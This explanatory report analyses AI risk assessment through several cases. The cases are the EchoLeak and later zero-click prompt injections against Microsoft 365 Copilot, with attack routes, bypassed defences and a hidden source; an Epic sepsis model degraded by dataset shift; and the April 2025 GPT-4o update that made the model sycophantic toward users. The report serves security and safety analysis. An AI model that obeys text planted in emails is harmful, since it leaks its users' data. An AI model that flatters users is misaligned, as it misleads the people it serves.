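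In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) identify the asset at risk as everything that the targeted employee can open. The attacker has no inside help and cannot query Copilot, which only staff can use, but can email the company like anyone else. The victim is an employee who occasionally asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The defences are a classifier that screens incoming text for planted instructions, a filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers, a browser rule that limits which sites the chat page may contact, and the company's spam filter. Reddy and Gujral assume that the attacker's email passes the spam filter because it is plain text without malware.

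The email stays in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question to which the email seems relevant. Copilot's search step then retrieves it together with internal documents and passes everything to the model. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes internal data into its answer, in a form that makes the employee's software send the data to the attacker. Aim Labs had to get past each of Microsoft's defences for the attack to work. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of its list of sources, so the employee would have seen nothing suspicious.

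Before Copilot, a plain email from a stranger could do little harm unless a person acted on it. The company's trust boundary was at the mail server, and a message that passed it could sit beside confidential emails with little risk. Once a model reads the whole mailbox and acts on what it reads, the company needs a trust boundary between individual emails.

### Untrusted text and private data in one model

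EchoLeak is a prompt injection attack, in which a language model mistakes data for instructions. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, explains that a model cannot consider where text came from. The user's question, the company's documents and the attacker's email reach it as one long string. Willison compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

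Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but they have no equally reliable method for language models, because the model receives both as ordinary sentences. The official record of EchoLeak classifies it as an established type of flaw, the failure to neutralise "special elements" before passing text to another component. A program can find all the special elements in a database command because they are certain characters, whereas any sentence in an email to a language model could be one.

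According to Willison, the same problem arises in every system that combines private data, text from outsiders and some way of sending data out. An analyst can check for these three conditions on a diagram of the system, without testing the model. The first two are hard to remove from Copilot, since people buy it to search their files and summarise their mail. Most of the practical defence therefore consists of blocking the ways data can be sent out.

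The alternative is to catch the incoming email, which Microsoft's classifier was supposed to do. Ravia (2025) explains why this is difficult in the Aim Labs report *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Instructions meant for Copilot can look like instructions to the colleague who receives the email, which are common in office email. There are also few good collections of real attacks that a classifier could learn from. The classifier is itself a learned model, and an attacker can rewrite a message until it gets through.

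Ravia proposes the name "LLM scope violation" for cases in which text from outside a company makes a model use the company's internal data without the user's consent. He argues that a precise name helps engineers build a precise defence, as it did when they distinguished stack overflows from other memory errors. Willison sees no need for a new term. The name matters less than the rule it implies, that text from outside the company should not affect what happens to data inside it. Engineers can design for that rule and test whether a system breaks it.

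### Two severity scores

Analysts commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines eight judgements into a score from 0 to 10. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two CVSS 3.1 ratings of EchoLeak, one by Microsoft and one by NIST.

| Judgement | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker can be | Anywhere on the network | Anywhere on the network |
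| Complexity of the attack | Low | Low |
| Access rights the attacker needs | None | None |
| Action needed from the user | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

The first four judgements measure how easy the attack is. Each has a fixed weight, and here both organisations get

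8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.9.

The three losses C, I and A also have fixed weights: 0.56 for high, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. They combine as 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A). For NIST, the combined loss is 0.56. Multiplying it by 6.42 gives an impact of 3.6, and the total is 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. For Microsoft, the combined loss is 0.66. Because the scope is changed, a different formula turns this into an impact of 4.7 and raises the total by 8%, which gives (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08 = 9.3.

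The scope is "changed" if a flaw in one component harms something under a different authority. Changing the scope alone would raise NIST's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the small loss of integrity accounts for the rest of the difference between the two scores. The two organisations therefore disagree mainly about where the trust boundary lies, and so whether Copilot and the data it searches are one system or two. Both scores make the flaw a high priority, but neither is as precise as its decimal place suggests.

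The formula also barely accounts for how reliably the attack works. Reliability can affect only the rating for attack complexity, which is either low or high. A model that follows planted instructions nine times in ten could easily get the same score as one that follows them half the time.

### The repair and what it left

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft did some initial work on it in the spring, completed the fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as fully mitigated, requires no action from customers and lists the flaw as not exploited. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation, though it judged that an attacker could automate the attack.

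Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the attack was designed so that victims would notice nothing, and Microsoft holds the relevant logs. To Ravia's knowledge, no setting available to customers' administrators would have prevented the attack. A Danish authority that had done a careful security assessment could have refused to use Copilot or limited what it could search, but could not have fixed the flaw.

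This went well as security work. The researchers identified an asset, showed a complete route to it and gave Microsoft specific gaps to close, and Microsoft closed them before the details were public. Reddy and Gujral matched every step of the attack to entries in NIST's catalogue of security controls, such as input validation, least privilege (giving each component only the access it needs) and control of information flows, so the old method had the right categories, at least for someone who already knew the attack.

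Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included stripping certain links and images from incoming mail and offering ways to keep outside messages away from Copilot. In the notation of worst-case loss W(A), such measures remove some attacks from the set A but leave the model f unchanged, so it can still follow instructions planted in emails. A patch can remove a conventional bug, which is either in the code or not, but a model follows planted text at a rate that may rise or fall with the wording of the email, the user's question and the version of the model.

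Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can try often. Suppose the model follows a planted instruction in one email out of a thousand, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of a thousand emails succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

This is why it matters whether a defence is inside or outside the model. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking external text with tags and telling the model never to obey anything between them. That would probably make attacks succeed less often, but it relies on the model to follow the rule, which again it may not always do. They also suggest controlling access by the origin of the text. If ordinary code keeps emails from strangers out of any request that involves confidential files, the wording of an email cannot get around the restriction. This makes the assistant less useful, since some questions can only be answered using both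 the emails and the files.

### More Copilot flaws in 2026

In the year and a half after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, several security firms found related flaws in Copilot, so EchoLeak was not an isolated bug.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the version of Copilot that searches company data. The employee only had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated part of the link as an instruction, which let the attacker exploit two long-familiar kinds of web flaw that would have been useless here on their own. The attacker could then reach anything the employee could open. Varonis had already used the same injection technique against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked on the business version. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*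 found no reports that anyone had exploited it.

SearchLeak's scores were also inconsistent. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the user has to click, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5 because it judged that no user action is needed. A flaw that requires a click and exposes a lot of confidential data scores 7.4 if the attack crosses a security boundary and 6.5 if it doesn't. So Microsoft seems to have counted a crossed boundary for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak, although both attacks used Copilot to reach the same kinds of data. Microsoft still rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale, according to The Next Web.

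In August, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) showed that a malicious document could let an outsider send prompts to an employee's Copilot session and read the replies. On 3 December, the team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more attacks that begin with an email and need no click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, one year on. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which also reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. Cato knew of no real-world use of the attacks. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

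The firms that found these flaws sell protection against them, and a famous product attracts more researchers, so the number of discoveries is a poor measure of whether Copilot is getting safer. Each attack also needed its own way past Microsoft's defences, which suggests that the patches make attackers work harder. But after each repair, researchers could still get Copilot to act on text from an outsider, though they had to find another way to get the text in or data out.

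None of these reports gives the rate at which the model follows planted instructions. To learn whether a new version is less likely to follow them, someone would have to test both versions on the same large set of planted instructions and compare the rates. Microsoft may well do this internally, but customers can learn from the vulnerability records only that particular attacks no longer work.

### FRAME, a security assessment for learned models

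Specialists found EchoLeak because they decided to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) offers a method for organisations that know their own system well but have no expert in attacks on machine learning. It ranks these attacks, scoring each from 0 to 10, and unlike CVSS it includes an estimate of how often an attack succeeds.

The organisation picks one type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire that ChatGPT has rewritten to suit the system. Some questions are about the model's task, data and architecture. Others are about the deployment setting, such as how easily this attacker could change the model's inputs or see its outputs, and the answers become numbers between 0 and 1. The organisation also rates how bad the consequences would be, from wrong outputs to leaked training data to slow service.

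FRAME combines the answers with a table that links each attack to the conditions it needs and the damage it does, and with a dataset of success rates that ChatGPT extracted from research published since 2010. Shapira and colleagues prepared both in advance. They checked 50 of the dataset's records by hand and found an average accuracy of 0.8. If the dataset has no match for the system, FRAME takes a weighted average over less similar cases, giving more weight to closer matches.

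For each attack, FRAME multiplies the scores of all the conditions that the attack needs, takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. Call this number N, and the published success rate R. The likelihood of a successful attack is q = N × R. FRAME works this out separately for digital attacks, such as doctored files, and physical ones, such as a sticker on a road sign, and combines them:

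q = 1 − (1 − q_digital)(1 − q_physical).

The risk score is S = 10 × q × I, where I is the impact. Suppose an attack has N = 0.8 and R = 0.9 in digital form, and N = 0.2 and R = 0.5 in physical form. Its likelihood is 0.72 in digital form and 0.10 in physical form, so q = 1 − 0.28 × 0.90 = 0.75. With an impact of 0.9, the score is 6.7.

The published formula for impact appears to be wrong. It multiplies together 1 − s for each consequence of severity s, so impact falls as the consequences get worse. Shapira and colleagues write that impact should grow with severity, so they presumably meant one minus that product. Two consequences with severities of 0.8 and 0.5 would then give an impact of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, instead of the 0.1 given by the printed formula.

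As the formula reads, the rescaling gives the most feasible attack on any system N = 1, even if every attack on that system is very hard. The scores can therefore rank the attacks on one system, but a score of 6 for one system and 4 for another does not mean that the first is in more danger.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six working systems:

- a model that scores product reviews for an online shop
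- a malware classifier for email
- a system that steers traffic in a mobile phone network
- a model that ranks images by quality
- a system that directs the beams of a communications satellite
- a classifier that judges whether products are relevant

The attacker considered for the review model poses as a buyer and submits reviews. Two ways of writing reviews that the model ranks too highly received the highest scores, 5.98 and 5.59. Attacks that slow the model down scored 2.85 and 2.74, and copying the model scored 2.68. The system's operators agreed with this order because manipulated reviews would damage the shop's credibility, while users would soon notice delays.

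Three experts on attacks against machine learning then assessed the results for all six systems. On average, they gave the overall ranking 9 out of 10. They gave the individual attacks at the top of the lists an average of 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance. These high ratings show that FRAME's lists look sensible to people who know the field, but the experts saw FRAME's answers before judging them and agreed on their ratings as a group. The system owners were judging a ranking based on their own answers to the questionnaire. The evaluation would have been more convincing if the experts had first ranked the attacks on their own, or if someone had carried out the attacks and compared the success rates.

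FRAME can also recalculate the scores after a defence. Shapira and colleagues give the example of adversarial retraining, in which developers train the model on attacks to make it resist them. If attacks on the retrained model succeed 30% of the time, FRAME multiplies the old score by 0.3, and the top score for the review model falls from 5.98 to 1.80. But the old score already includes a success rate. If attacks succeeded 60% of the time before and 30% afterwards, the risk has halved, and a score of 6 from digital attacks alone should fall to 3. FRAME would give 1.8, overstating the benefit of the defence.

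FRAME probably would not have found EchoLeak. None of the six systems is an assistant that reads other people's text and acts on it, and 56% of the publications in the dataset are about computer vision. For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues propose assessing each model separately and merging the lists. EchoLeak's route ran through a mailbox, a search function, a model and a chat page, so an assessor who looked only at the model would have missed most of it. It seems feasible to combine a conventional analysis, which would find the routes, with something like FRAME's R, which would record how often the model follows an attacker's instructions.

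### A wrong summary with no attacker

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise a long email exchange with a supplier. The emails set a notice period of 90 days for ending the contract. Copilot confidently writes 30 days, the employee relies on it and gives notice too late, and the company has to pay for another year. Nobody planted anything in the emails, and every component ran normally.

A security analyst following the usual steps finds nothing to record. The emails, which are the asset, are unchanged, and only the right person has read them. Nothing crossed a trust boundary, and without an attacker there is no attack route. In CVSS, the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all zero, so the overall score is 0, however much money the company loses. CVSS rates what happens when someone exploits a vulnerability, and nobody has exploited one, so the score stays at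 0 even though an analyst could argue that a false summary is a loss of integrity.

FRAME comes slightly closer. Its questionnaire covers how serious it would be if the model gave an incorrect output for a specific input, but only when an attack causes the error. Even if the company answered 0.9, FRAME would have no attack to combine that score with.

Suppose the supplier had hidden a sentence in an email to make Copilot write 30 days. The employee would read the same summary and the company would lose the same money, but this time the analyst would record a prompt injection with a loss of integrity. If the analyst rated that loss as low, recorded no loss of confidentiality and otherwise kept NIST's judgements for EchoLeak, the score would be 5.3. Microsoft could fix the flaw and publish an advisory, but Copilot could still get notice periods wrong without an attack. The privacy assessment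 would not cover that error either, because the notice period in a contract between two companies is not personal data.

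## A hospital sepsis model used on new patients

The misread notice period was an invented example, but a real failure has occurred in hospitals without any attack or data theft. It concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and becomes more deadly the longer treatment is delayed. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when a score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

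### The validation at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from patients without it. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the result at Michigan was 0.63.

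With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert would probably have mattered most for them.

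According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds.

Much of the gap may have come from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after the intervention. Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Both the patients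 and the definition of sepsis therefore differ between the 0.63 result and Epic's figures, and the validation alone cannot show how much each contributed to the gap.

The timing of a prediction matters because some of the model's inputs reflect what doctors already suspect. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 adults in which the model appeared accurate when its predictions came after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance, once the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment.

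There is better evidence that the mix of patients affected the model's performance. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

### The switch-off in April 2020

The Michigan sample ended just before the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, the same hospital's clinical AI committee deactivated the model because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chaired the committee, describe this in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They blame changes in the patients' demographic characteristics (an input shift) and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis (a relation shift). A feverish patient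 in April 2020 might well have had COVID-19 instead of a bacterial infection.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. Between three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

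Some of that rise occurred because the remaining patients were sicker on average after hospitals cancelled planned operations. If the hospitals had lost only patients without alerts and nothing else had changed, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have raised the share to 14%. That would account for a little under half of the rise, but not for the extra 410 alerts a day.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show how many of the extra alerts were false. Many of the patients were seriously ill, so some of those alerts may have been correct. But Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even correct alerts may not help much if the hospital designed its response for bacterial sepsis. They also write that Michigan "paused" the alerts, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had complained. The model was back in service by 2024, when a new version replaced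 it.

Most shifts are less abrupt. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes another sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Nurses would be unlikely to notice a change of that size spread over nine years.

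### What a privacy or security review would have recorded

A privacy assessor reviewing the Epic model in 2019 would have had many kinds of patient data to record. Dutta and colleagues list the current version's inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures. The assessor would have asked who could see the scores, how long the hospital kept them and whether Epic received any patient data. The answers would have been the same in April 2020, because the same data still went to the same people for the same purpose. An assessor who followed the EDPS's later advice on data drift might also have asked about accuracy.

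The US health privacy law, HIPAA, also requires hospitals to analyse risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data. An analyst would have considered stolen records, ransomware and perhaps someone tampering with the scores. Since NIST counts natural disasters as threats, the analyst could also have listed a pandemic, but as a cause of staff shortages or overloaded computers. The analyst's job did not include asking what a fever would mean in a pandemic. In April 2020 the records were confidential and unaltered, and the model was running. Only the hospital's decision to switch the model off fits the analyst's categories, because it made the model unavailable.

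### Version 2

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and it used the same weights at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train or tune it on its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, which had all tuned the model first. Dutta and colleagues studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, which had trained the model locally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the untuned version on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine. All three studies defined sepsis using versions of Sepsis-3,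 a different clinical definition from the one used in the 2021 validation.

| Test | Version | AUROC per patient | Cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, tuned | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

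The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the old one scored between 0.65 and 0.84. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from local tuning, because the untuned model at Tufts did about as well per patient as the tuned ones elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier tests and found an AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of these studies had tested first-generation models. That is reasonable, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025.

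The good figures for version 2 also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong, Currey and colleagues discarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught 42% of sepsis cases there (0.6 × 0.7), not 60%.

Tuttle and colleagues add that scoring the model once per patient overstates how well it works for a nurse, who gets alerts one at a time. When they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeated alerts. In the Tufts data, silencing them for eight hours lowered the AUROC further, to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed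 a later true one.

### Local validation and silent trials

In a local validation, a hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it. It first has to decide what counts as sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the same encounters contained 5,832 cases under one official definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under a third, and the model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. After choosing a definition, the hospital compares the model's past scores with what happened to the patients, leaving out scores produced after doctors had begun to act. It calculates how many cases the model catches and how many alerts are false, overall and for separate patient groups, and uses the results to choose an alert threshold.

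A hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases at Emory's threshold.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients and the hospital stores the scores without showing them to clinicians. Mass General Brigham trained its model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and ran it silently from March to August 2024. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but about eight in nine flagged patients did not have it. Dutta and colleagues calculated the model's performance for each week and found no drift.

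Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from staff, shows whether its inputs arrive in time, while a test on old records can easily hide delays. Because the alerts can't influence treatment, the outcomes are also cleaner than any the hospital will get once staff see the alerts. A silent trial cannot show whether nurses will act on the alerts or whether patients will benefit. Even a careful trial in 2019 would have included no patients with COVID-19.

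### The population stability index

Once the model is in use, the hospital needs to know whether its patients still resemble those in the trial. A common measure is the population stability index. The hospital divides the patients into groups, for example by age or score, and compares each group's share now, a, with its expected share from the earlier data, e:

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e), summed over the groups.

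If the shares have not changed, every term is zero. A group that has grown adds a positive amount, and so does one that has shrunk, because both factors are then negative. Suppose that 90% of patients used to be under 75 and 10% were older, and that the split is now 50/50. Then

(0.5 − 0.9) · ln(0.5/0.9) + (0.5 − 0.1) · ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.24 + 0.64 = 0.88.

By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, an index below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major shift, so 0.88 is very large. The same change in the share of night images nearly tripled the pedestrian detector's error rate. But the index measures only the change in the shares, so it would be 0.88 even for a model that worked equally well on both groups and made no more errors than before.

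The alert counts from 2020 show that the rule of thumb can also be too loose. If patients are split into those with and without an alert, the rise in the share with alerts from 9% to 21% gives an index of only about 0.12. A week earlier, that share had already risen by more than half, to 15%, but the index was about 0.03, well inside the stable range. Dividing the scores more finely could have given a higher value. Still, a hospital that watched only this index, with the usual limits, might have reacted later than the nurses did, and a plain chart of daily alerts would have been more useful to it.

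The index also cannot detect a pure relation shift, because its formula contains no outcomes. Suppose a model raises an alert for every patient with a fever. Out of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a fever, and 200 of those have sepsis. Then a new virus replaces many of the bacterial infections, so 1,000 patients still have a fever but only 50 of them have sepsis. The share of correct alerts has dropped from 20% to 5%, but the index is zero because the share of patients with a fever is still 10%.

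Something similar may happen when a laboratory changes a test. Finlayson and colleagues explain in their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that older troponin tests were almost never positive except after a heart attack, while newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in many conditions. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of monitoring across several hospitals, found no data shift when two of the hospitals adopted the more sensitive test, though the monitoring did detect changes in the number of other tests a hospital ordered. A doctor who knew about the new troponin test would have had reason to recheck a model even though the monitoring found no shift.

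### Late outcomes and treated patients

The outcomes needed to detect a relation shift arrive late. In the four health systems that tested version 2, the median stay for sepsis patients was between 6 and 11 days, and billing codes usually come later. Cases are also few, with Michigan averaging about 56 a week (2,552 over 45 weeks). If the true sensitivity were 33%, the sensitivity measured each week would vary between roughly 21% and 45% by chance alone. A small hospital might need months to distinguish a real decline from noise.

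Treatment is a harder problem, because a useful alert leads doctors to prevent the outcome that the model predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a model can then appear to get worse the more it helps patients. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent 20 of those 40 from deteriorating. In the records, only 20% of the alerts now appear correct, when the true figure is 40%. A hospital that relied on the lower figure might abandon a model that was helping.

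Ansari and colleagues propose to correct the figure by estimating the model's effect on outcomes. Here the model has lowered the overall rate of deterioration by 20 in 1,000, or 0.02, and it flags a share of 0.1 of patients. The corrected figure is

0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40.

The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how much the treatment helps and no hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, whereas the sepsis model makes a new one every 15 minutes. The hospital could instead get clean data by withholding the alerts for randomly chosen patients, but this could put those patients at risk once staff rely on the alerts.

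With sepsis, treatment can also bias the result in the model's favour. Under the Sepsis-3 definition as Wong, Currey and colleagues applied it, a patient counts as a case only if doctors have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help make the patient count as a case, and the alert then counts as correct. The researchers found no noticeable change in the sepsis rate after version 2 was introduced, which is some reassurance. But version 2 replaced a model that was already sending alerts, so the earlier rate may have contained the same bias.

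### Rules for retraining, withdrawal and updates

Monitoring is useful only if someone has to act on the results. Before using the model, the hospital should therefore write down what it will measure, how often, which values require action and who can switch the model off. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example for a model that identifies high-risk patients. Staff review the model's accuracy every quarter and must revalidate it if the prevalence of the condition shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72.

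Crossing such a limit is a reason to investigate, but retraining may be the wrong response. Finlayson and colleagues cite a change in US payment rules after which the number of recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. That increase would have triggered the 10% rule, but a model retrained on the new records would have learned the new billing habits. Retraining would also have been difficult in April 2020, because the hospital had only a few weeks of data on a new disease. Switching the model off first was sensible, and it was possible because staff could still look for sepsis without it. A hospital has to maintain that ability if it wants to keep the option of withdrawing a model.

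Hospitals also depend on the manufacturer for updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set out a procedure for updates in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits a plan of future changes together with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

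Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For a sepsis model, the first part might allow yearly retraining on the same kinds of input. The second might require a silent trial on recent patients, with a minimum sensitivity and a maximum number of false alerts, and a way to restore the old version. The third would weigh the benefit of newer data against risks such as worse results for a small group of patients. If the manufacturer later wanted the model to also read doctors' notes, that change would fall outside this plan and could require a new application.

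These plans make it easier to repair a model after a shift, but they apply only to products that manufacturers submit to the FDA, and they govern changes to the model. The sepsis model had not changed in April 2020, so a plan would have helped only if it had also required someone to monitor the patients and the alerts. Such monitoring is still unusual, and according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated.

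## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a way that made it agree with users too readily and praise them too much, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This problem came from a change to the model, whereas the sepsis alerts went wrong in April 2020 because the patients had changed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that a user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

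### How user ratings entered the reward

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and gives the cause as too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and the tests.

To update ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains a base model on good example answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

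The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Let the total reward be

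(1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating.

An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the user score has a weight w of 0.3, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69, but at w = 0.4 the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If w starts at 0.2 and two teams each make a change that adds 0.1, training still favours the honest answer after either change alone, but favours the flattering one after both.

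### Why the release went ahead

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B tests also looked good. In these tests, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the users with the new version preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

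Before the release, some of the expert testers who try out each new model told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The sources disagree on how specific they were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a sycophancy test, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good quantitative results. It relied on the results, and later called this "the wrong call".

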